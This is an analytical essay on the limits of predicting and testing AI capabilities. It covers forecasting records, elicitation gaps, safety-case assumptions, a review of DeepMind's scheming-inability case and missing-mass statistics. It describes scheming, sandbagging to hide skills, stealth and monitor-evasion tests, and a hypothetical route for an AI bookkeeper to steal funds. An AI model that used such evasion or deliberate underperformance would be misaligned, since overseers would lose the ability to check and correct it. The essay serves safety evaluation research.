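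A related capability relies on facts rather than style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the identifying details from the profiles of 338 Hacker News forum users who had linked their accounts to their real names, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify them. It correctly identified 226 and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts are easier to find than most, and that a skilled human investigator would recognise the same clues. They think the models make deanonymization cheap enough to do to everybody, but don't necessarily exceed what people can do.

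The general area was known well before Piper's drafts. Scholars have long identified authors by their style, privacy researchers had been linking anonymous records to named people for decades, and by 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues had published tests of how well language models infer personal details from text. But this particular skill came to wide attention only through a journalist's private habit, and the prominent evaluation programmes focused mostly on weapons and hacking. It is arguably the best candidate for an unanticipated capability among these cases, though some tester may have recorded it earlier.

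Experience with a later model suggests that one test can't settle such questions. After Anthropic released Opus 4.8, *Claude doesn't know who you are* reported that the newer model refused the task much more often and never identified the article's author when it did guess. Some readers thought Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, while others thought the ability had weakened for unrelated reasons. One reader said that Claude had been able to recognise him since Opus 4.5, well before the test became popular, and that Opus 4.8 had done so once and then failed on another piece. A team that began with Opus 4.8 might have recorded that Claude models can't do this.

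### Locating photographs

The case of photographs shows how easily people can say "nobody foresaw this" when they mean that nobody they know did. In late April 2025, less than two weeks after the release of OpenAI's o3 model, a blogger called Patterson reported that o3 had beaten a master-level player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people work out where a street photograph was taken, even when the image files carried false location data. This surprised many people. But the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a bibliography that its editor still updates, lists a February 2025 study by Jay and colleagues on how precisely such models infer where a picture was taken. Researchers had named the skill and started measuring it two months before it drew wide public attention, and most people had missed how good the models were getting.

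### The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking was already a recognized AI capability by 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had been tracking it since 2023. Models could barely complete beginners' exercises at first, and the institute made its tests harder as they improved. Anthropic also had its own tests, and its staff discovered the jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability before any outside release. They began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model and its restrictions on 7 April.

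In one of those tests, Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably in a version of the browser with some of its defences removed. It also solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from a standard hacking benchmark, on each of ten tries. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer much use for assessing its best models.

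It matters whether Anthropic trained for these skills, because developers are less likely to watch for skills they didn't train. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes them as a by-product of coding and other general training. Anthropic's short description of the training data in the system card covers public web pages, private datasets and text from other models, but doesn't mention whether security exercises were included. Outsiders can't check the claim, but it is plausible because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one.

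Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives an idea of how wrong someone following AI progress would have been. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures this progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. In exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack, the AI model Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Companies using the model reported a surge of discoveries, but they were also spending far more on looking. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

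A forecaster who was off by seven months still imagined the capability and only got the timing wrong. That error matters to a team whose tests are supposed to measure the next model, because the model may get full marks and leave the team with no harder test to give it.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Testers had already listed the skill involved, but where the models used it was a surprise.

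### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Sudden jumps in performance have caused a long argument about "emergent" abilities, which people often take to be about whether AI can surprise us. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size, then improved steeply. If abilities appear this way, nobody can foresee them by extrapolating from smaller models, because those models' scores are flat.

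In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*<sup>10</sup>. As models grow and *q* rises steadily, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% when *q* is 50% to 11% at 80%, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. The model's skill at each digit improved smoothly, and a researcher who had counted correct digits would have foreseen the rise. They found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules, one of which was this kind of exact match.

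This explains many of the jumps, but they can still be harmful. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A computer attack that is 90% correct usually fails, so the person defending the network cares about *q*<sup>10</sup> rather than *q*.

Later work has complicated both positions. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring rules. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that giving small models extra training on a task made the jump in performance appear earlier, which helped them predict when larger models would manage the task without the extra training. In the best cases, they could predict this for models trained with about four times as much computing power.

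Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right and every ability grows along a smooth curve, someone has to measure an ability to see it growing. Snell's method needs a task to train on, and counting correct digits needs a set of sums. It's quite possible that successive Claude models got steadily better at recognising authors, and that a chart of the probability they gave to the right name would have shown no sudden jump. But there was no well-known chart of that kind, so Piper saw the previous model name the wrong writer for her film review one week and the new model get it right the next. The emergence dispute is about how much warning people can get of a capability they are already measuring, so it has little bearing on capabilities that nobody has named.

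### How good are forecasts of named capabilities?

There are good data on capabilities that somebody has named. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened in AI.

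The best-known question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had given a probability of 9.3%, and experts 21.4%, to the result that models achieved on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and 20.1% and 43.5% for a test of reading comprehension.

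Events with a 2.3% probability do happen, and the four questions weren't independent, since the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Even so, the forecasters underestimated AI each time. The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times more than they did. Their caution about AI may have come from a habit of expecting little change, which works well elsewhere. Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that then didn't occur.

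A mistaken forecast about AI's abilities in biology bears more directly on safety. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained certain capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which the median respondent expected to happen after 2030. The researchers then had virologists take the test and found that models had already reached that threshold.

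The model was OpenAI's o3, and the comparison dates from April 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably met a second threshold, on long written questions about making biological threats. The forecasters had thought about the danger, agreed on a test for it, and judged that a model passing the test would make an epidemic several times more likely, but they were still off by at least five years. A testing programme that used their dates to decide what to build next would have started years too late.

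People who follow AI closely can make much better predictions over a short period. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, and predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
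| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The Cybench forecast was off by 20 percentage points. The OSWorld forecast originally looked close, but a later update to the result widened the gap to nearly 13 points. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench predictions had not extended the existing trend, and many assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

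The respondents were an unusual group. They came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. Some also saw OpenAI's o3 results, which had raised several of the scores, before they answered. Their success shows that well-informed forecasters can predict benchmark scores well a year ahead when there is a trend to extend. They did worse where there was less of a trend. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They also expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

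### The laboratory trial

Nearly all the errors so far have been underestimates of what AI could do. The laboratory trial with 153 participants is the important exception. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave novices eight weeks and all the materials they needed to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. One group had the internet, and the other also had several of the leading models of mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

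In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results came in, to predict how many participants would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

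The trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure, whereas forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate. The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Only 17 virologists took part, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

The models could still have provided a modest benefit despite the null result. With 153 participants, these percentages correspond to about four people who succeeded with AI and five without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. That range excludes a gain of 15 points, which is the gap between the two median forecasts.

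The results of this trial and the virology test are compatible because the tasks were different. On the written test, o3 answered questions about experiments that experts found difficult, while the trial required people with little experience to keep cells alive themselves. Forecasters underestimated the models and overestimated what beginners could do with them. The trial also provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the models of late 2026. Forecasters who knew the results still expected only 7% of the AI-assisted novices to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, but these forecasts may be unreliable given the errors in the earlier ones.

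### Surprises that nobody wrote down

People remember surprises and forget the times when things went as expected. Each new model translates a bit better and writes somewhat cleaner code, as nearly everyone predicted, and no one writes essays about that. Someone who collects striking cases will therefore get the impression that AI is always surprising. The same bias affects reports of a single test. By one reader's account, about half of those who repeated Piper's test found that Claude could identify people and half found that it couldn't, but the successes spread further. The test on 15,000 reviews is better evidence than any number of personal stories because Desai and colleagues counted the failures too.

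Forecasting studies avoid much of this problem because the researchers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. A milder version remains, because whoever chose the questions probably favoured dramatic milestones and benchmarks with plenty of room for improvement, and most of the questions in the 2022 tournament have no answer yet. Still, readers can see the correct forecasts alongside the wrong ones. The questions were mostly sensible, but forecasters often got the dates wrong, sometimes by years. These errors usually came from underestimating how well models would do on tests, though in the one laboratory trial forecasters overestimated how well people using the models would do.

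No similar summary is possible for capabilities that nobody named. The cases above can't be turned into a rate, because there is no count of the capabilities that testers correctly anticipated. The list of known surprises also omits every capability that no one has found yet, a second bias that works against the first. If the reader was right that Opus 4.5 was the first model to recognise him, widely used models could recognise authors for some time before many people checked, and this came to light because writers were curious enough to ask. A capability that nobody is curious about could go unnoticed for much longer.

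The known surprises involve things that some people could already do, such as recognising an author, working out where a photograph was taken or breaking into a network, and none of them produced a new kind of harm. That is real evidence against the idea that AI systems routinely do things beyond human conception. But it comes from models that people could mostly still check, and only from surprises that people were able to recognise. An ability with no human counterpart would be harder to notice, for the same reasons that it would be harder to predict.

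Developers could improve this record with little effort. Before each release, a company could list every capability its testers had considered, including those they dismissed, and deposit the list with an outside body. If somebody later found a new capability, the outside body could check whether it was on the list. After a few years, a count of the capabilities that testers had missed could replace the anecdotes.

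## What does it show when a model fails every test on the list?

In tests for dangerous capabilities, failure is the reassuring result. But even if a company lists those capabilities as carefully as it can and its new model fails a test for each one, the results alone don't show that the model can't do the things on the list, or that it can't cause serious harm.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

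A failed test shows only that one combination of instructions, tools and effort didn't work. To establish an upper bound, the most a model can do, every realistic combination would have to fail, and testers can't try them all. A single success is enough to show that the model can do at least this much, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound, however many other attempts fail.

Lower bounds also need some care. A model that saw the answers in training can pass a test from memory. As Barnett and Thiergart note, a model that gets 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably get about 60% on further questions from the same set, but this doesn't establish how well it would do on real networks.

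The GPT-4 Turbo result mentioned earlier shows how little a failure can show about a model's limits. The test, from a 2024 benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, concerned buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program set aside for it. Google's Project Naptime raised the model's score from 5% to 71% with scaffolding that included tools such as a debugger. Given this scaffolding and several attempts at each flaw, the model exploited all of them. The 5% accurately measured the model in one set-up, but as an estimate of the model's limit it was too low by a factor of 20.

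Repetition alone can make a large difference. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. This matters more when failing has few consequences, as when someone tests an attack on their own copy of a program. Repeated failures against a bank's live systems would probably set off an alarm.

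### How large is the gap now?

Barnett and Thiergart thought that the capabilities of models newer than GPT-4 Turbo might be easier to elicit, because developers would train the models to use tools and they would rely less on special scaffolding. But recent measurements show that at least one part of the test set-up still matters a great deal, namely how much computing the model is allowed to use.

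McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and hacking. Evaluators usually limit each attempt to a certain number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers raised that limit to between 10 and 1,000 times the usual level and ran each model five times on each task. When a run grew too long for the model to take in at once, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could also submit an answer, keep working and submit another. They deliberately kept these methods simple, so even their higher scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

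Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well beyond the usual token limits, and newer models generally gained more than older ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect on hacking with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher limit also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster. A government that relied on tests at the lower limit would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how quickly they were improving.

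Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often include the most worrying ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on such simulations, it found that the model's performance was still improving at the limit.

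Testers have better evidence of a limit when a model's score stops rising with more tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score in the AISI study levelled off within the usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed, yet did hardly any better in simulations with a much larger budget. So running out of tokens doesn't prove that more would have helped. But a plateau shows only that more tokens don't help in that set-up. Naptime improved GPT-4 Turbo's score by changing its tools, and a bigger token budget without those tools might not have helped.

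In the hacking runs, the model also found out whether each submission was correct, which makes the task easier. That is fairly realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. It would be less realistic for tasks where mistakes take weeks to show up. AISI likewise finds that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't say how those capabilities were elicited. Some evaluators already treat their own results this way. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, a research organisation known for its estimates of AI time horizons, regards its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

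### The assumptions behind a safety case

Even perfect elicitation would not be enough to show that a model is unable to cause harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions that evaluators make when they call an existing model safe because it failed their tests: that they have considered every way the model could cause harm, that they have adequately elicited its capabilities, and that their proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous tasks.

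Failure on a proxy task rules out a dangerous capability only if the proxy is a necessary step, so that a model which can't do it can't do the dangerous thing either. A proxy can closely resemble the real task without meeting this condition. Suppose evaluators ask a model to write an attack for a newly announced software flaw, and it fails. Writing one is a realistic hacking task, but the model might still break into a network by downloading an attack that somebody else wrote.

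*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal version. Evaluators start with a graph of the capabilities that could lead to a harm, with arrows showing which depend on which. They write and run tasks to measure these capabilities, convert each result into a probability that the model can do the task, and combine these into an overall probability. In practice, evaluators rarely draw the graph or write down the probabilities, which makes gaps harder to notice.

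If a capability is in the graph but has no test, evaluators can write one, or show that models that do badly on the existing tests are also weak in that capability. A graph that leaves out a capability altogether is much harder to fix. Balesni and colleagues suggest consulting more varied experts and updating the graph as research advances, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring it is complete.

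They also require evaluators to elicit something close to the model's best possible performance, or to know how to extrapolate to it. For example, evaluators could use past improvements in elicitation to estimate how much ten times the effort would raise the score. This would give them a probable upper bound, which is weaker than a proof but much better than treating the latest score as the limit. The estimate could still be too low if a new technique improved scores far more than earlier ones did.

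### One missing route

A small example shows how much the risk estimate depends on a complete graph. Suppose a company wants an AI model to do its bookkeeping, and evaluators ask whether the model could steal a large sum. They think of two routes. The model could break into the payment system, or it could phone the treasurer and pretend to be the finance director. Each route needs two capabilities. The model fails the tests for all four capabilities, but because elicitation is imperfect, the evaluators assign a 10% chance that it has each one. If these chances are independent, each route has a 1% chance of being open, and there is about a 2% chance that at least one is.

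Nobody thought of a third route, in which the model replaces a supplier's bank details with a thief's and lets the next regular payment go through.

| Route | Capabilities needed, with the chance that the model has each | Chance that the route is open |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the payment system | Find a flaw (10%); write an attack (10%) | 1% |
| Impersonate the finance director | Imitate the voice (10%); answer the treasurer's questions (10%) | 1% |
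| Change a supplier's bank details (not on the list) | Edit the record (90%); make the edit look routine (90%) | 81% |

With the missing route included, the chance that the model could steal the money is about 81%, even though every test result is correct. If better tests of the listed capabilities cut each 10% chance to 1%, the evaluators' estimate would fall from 2% to 0.02%, but the true figure would stay at about 81%.

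The missing capability is also an ordinary one. Bookkeepers edit supplier records every day, and the company wants the model because it can do this sort of work. A list of dangerous capabilities is likely to leave out ordinary skills that become dangerous only in a particular job.

Careful evaluators could add an allowance for routes they have missed. If they think there is a 5% chance that an unlisted route is open, their overall estimate can't fall below 5%, however badly the model does on the listed tests. But they can't tell from the test results whether 5% is right. The right allowance depends on how likely they were to think of a route if one existed, which also determines how much evidence a failed search provides.

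### A skill that every route needs

Supporters of inability arguments can reasonably reply that evaluators don't need a complete list of routes if every route, listed or not, requires some skill that the model lacks. Suppose the company's bank holds each payment for two days, and the treasurer checks every one before the bank releases it. Any theft then has to get past the treasurer. If the model can't deceive her, it can't steal the money by changing a supplier's details, even if the evaluators never thought of that route.

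This argument has the same form as the argument that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. It also lets evaluators test one skill thoroughly instead of spreading their effort over dozens.

However, the claim that every route needs this skill also covers routes nobody has imagined, so evaluators can't establish it by going through the routes they know. They need some other reason to believe it, such as a fact about how the bank releases money. A single exception would refute it. For example, if the treasurer approves payments to familiar suppliers in bulk, the model can change the bank details without having to deceive anyone who is checking them.

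Evaluators must also show that the model lacks the skill, which requires an upper bound on its ability. Occasionally they can get one without testing. Balesni and colleagues give the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model that can't process audio because of its architecture and training data. Nobody can yet tell from a model's architecture and training data whether it has a skill like deception.

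Balesni and colleagues apply the idea to scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. A model can't scheme unless it can work out that its overseers could stop it from reaching its goal, and then decide to play along, evade them or change what they want. This claim is convincing because it follows almost directly from the definition, but for the same reason it has little bearing on other harms. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that a person or another AI system could fine-tune a model to carry out a harmful plan that it could not have devised itself.

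### Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro based on necessary skills. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside team's three-month review of it. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week and had limited contact with the company.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model used inside the company, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would need two skills to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to use that knowledge to its advantage. Based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both skills and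 so could not cause severe harm. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and listing many of its weak points, but they couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research.

DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth rests on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or data to support this, and they offered counterexamples in which ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change that nobody had to hide. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused billions of dollars in losses. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost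 more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

Both examples were accidents, and DeepMind's reasoning was about scheming, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike outage refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. A misaligned model with the same access could make a similar change on purpose. It would have to make the change look innocent, but that might take much less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

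A model's surroundings can also make up for skills it lacks. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself in single sessions. In everyday use, a model might have internal documents in its prompts, notes from earlier sessions, or broad permissions that an engineer granted in a hurry. It could then have information about its situation that it would never have found in the tests.

The tests covered less than one would expect from their number. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They found useful evidence in only two of the five stealth tests, the ones in which the model had to cover its tracks or get past a monitoring program. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked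 top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. These are expert judgements, and the reviewers considered the probabilities behind them too subjective to report as numbers.

The reviewers also objected that the results might be lower bounds on the model's abilities, because a model that deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) can score as low as one that lacks the skill. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility, and that better scaffolding might raise the scores. The objection is especially damaging to an argument based on necessary skills, because its whole conclusion depends on an upper bound on the model's ability in one or two of them.

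Finally, the reviewers compared the case with practice in other industries, where engineers typically have to show that the probability of a severely harmful failure is around one in a billion. The reviewers said no known method can show this through black-box testing alone, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs. DeepMind had 16 tests, while engineers would need about three billion trials without a failure, even in ideal conditions, to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

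The comparison is somewhat unfair, since DeepMind was asking whether a model has a skill, not how often a part breaks. Engineers in other industries also don't rely on testing alone to reach failure rates of one in a billion. They analyse the design, control how people build and change the system, and learn from operating it. But this supports the reviewers' broader point that a model's failure on tests shouldn't be the only evidence when a mistake could cost billions of dollars. The reviewers claimed only that the safety case hadn't justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

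Such a safety case can also expire quickly. DeepMind meant its conclusion to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The case relies on models being poor at skills such as planning and understanding their situation, but developers are trying to improve those skills because they make models more useful.

### Human attackers and autonomous systems

How much the missing upper bound matters depends on who would use the capability. If the worry is misuse, evaluators only have to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, because an ability that no attacker can elicit doesn't help attackers.

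Evaluators have some advantages over attackers. They can test a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably do better than amateurs but may not match a state with specialists and plenty of money. If the developer publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them, attackers can fine-tune it too. Attackers also have more time, because they can keep trying as long as the model is available. As computing gets cheaper, more of them will be able to afford the budgets at which AISI found the best performance.

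On the other hand, a state with skilled hackers may not try to get a model to hack if the model is worse at it than its own staff. Barnett and Thiergart therefore think sophisticated attackers are less of a concern as long as models don't significantly exceed human abilities. This argument isn't reassuring if a model can do something new, or can do mediocre work so cheaply that an attacker can run it thousands of times.

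A misaligned system acting on its own may use abilities that no person has elicited, so evaluators have to get close to its true limit rather than match what a human attacker could elicit. Fine-tuning can help reveal skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known kinds of software flaw, but nobody can supply training examples of an attack that nobody has discovered. The system may also find a way to cause harm that doesn't require skill at the proxy tasks. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators might be able to justify their assumptions about misuse of existing models, but that it is unclear how they could do so for autonomous systems.

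A system may not be able to use every ability that testers failed to bring out, though. GPT-4 Turbo did badly on buffer overflows until people built better tools for it, and it probably would not have built them itself. An ability that depends on clever human scaffolding may be available to an attacker but not to the model acting alone. This is less reassuring for newer models, because a system that can write and run programs can make some of its own tools and keep trying longer than the testers allowed.

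Thorough tests before release can come early enough to prevent misuse, unless someone steals the model first. But a misaligned system could cause harm before those tests are complete, either during training or while the developer's staff are using it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation meant to measure their hacking skills was still running.

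## Can we estimate how much testing has missed?

The figure of three billion clean trials for a failure rate of one in a billion comes from a simple statistical rule that applies even to events nobody has named. Other methods use the oddities already found in a sample to estimate how many remain to be found. Biologists, code breakers and software testers have used these methods for decades, and some researchers now apply them to AI.

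### When nothing has gone wrong

Suppose a system shows some behaviour with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance that the behaviour never appears in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small *p*, this is about 5% when *n* times *p* is 3, because e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. So if testers run *n* trials and never see the behaviour, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

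A behaviour that never appears in 3,000 trials could still occur at a rate as high as 1 in 1,000. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a tester needs 2,996 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at that rate, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 may be tolerable for a spelling mistake. But a popular AI system can be used a billion times, so even very rare behaviours can occur many times. If a system does something once in a million uses, 3,000 trials have only a 0.3% chance of revealing it, yet it will happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

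| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the rate | Occurrences in a billion uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Testers don't have to name the behaviour beforehand. If they read 3,000 transcripts looking for anything alarming and find nothing, the rule puts an upper limit on the rate of everything they would have found alarming. It puts no limit on problems they would have missed, such as a subtle flaw that a coding assistant leaves in a program.

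### Counting the kinds that turned up once

Tests of a general-purpose system usually turn up many kinds of event, some often and others only once. The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds that have not yet appeared in the sample. The standard estimate of it, called the Good-Turing estimate, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size.

Suppose a company picks 1,000 sessions with an AI office assistant at random and sorts them by kind of task. Some kinds, such as drafting emails, appear hundreds of times. Sixty kinds appear only once each, including correcting a knitting pattern and translating a parking fine. Since 60/1,000 is 6%, there is about a 6% chance that the next session will involve a kind of task that didn't appear in the first 1,000.

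This works because any session can be treated as the latest one and compared with the other 999. Its kind is missing from those 999 only if that kind appears once in the whole sample, which is true of 60 of the 1,000 sessions. A session picked at random therefore has a 6% chance of being a new kind, and one more session should have nearly the same chance.

*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) gives the algebra. After *n* observations, a kind with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> to the missing mass on average. It adds *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> to the expected number of kinds seen once, which is about *n* times as much. The number of kinds seen once, divided by *n*, therefore estimates the missing mass. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are or what the unseen ones are like, which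 makes it attractive to anyone worried about unknown unknowns.

The estimate can be imprecise, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds whatever the probabilities of the different kinds. For 1,000 samples, the bound is about 16 percentage points with 95% confidence, so the company can conclude only that its missing mass is below about 22%. With 100,000 samples, the bound shrinks to 1.6 points. Errors are usually much smaller, because the bound has to cover the worst case.

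Very small missing masses are harder to estimate. Favaro and Naulet prove that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true value for every distribution. For example, if no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but the true figure could be one in a million. Over a billion uses, the company would then expect about a thousand cases that the estimate did not predict.

### From code breaking to software

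Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on the problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), they wanted better ways to estimate probabilities in language so that they could break codes. Good published the method in 1953, and ecologists adopted it to estimate how many species a survey had missed.

In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted asked how many words Shakespeare knew. His works contain 884,647 words, including 31,534 different ones, of which 14,376 appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate gives a 1.6% chance that the next word in a new work would be one he had never used before. When a scholar attributed a 429-word poem to him in 1985, the estimate predicted about seven new words, and the poem had nine. That is a good result for the method if Shakespeare wrote the poem, which many scholars doubt.

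Efron and Thisted also estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that he never used. An estimate of this sort is much less secure than the chance that the next word is new. To predict how many new kinds would turn up in further sampling *t* times as large as the first sample, the basic formula takes the number of kinds seen once, twice, three times and so on (*n*<sub>1</sub>, *n*<sub>2</sub>, *n*<sub>3</sub>) and computes

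*n*<sub>1</sub>*t* − *n*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sup>2</sup> + *n*<sub>3</sub>*t*<sup>3</sup> − …

This works well when *t* is 1 or less. When *t* is 10, one extra kind that happens to appear three times changes the estimate by 1,000. Smoothed versions give less weight to the later terms, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it.

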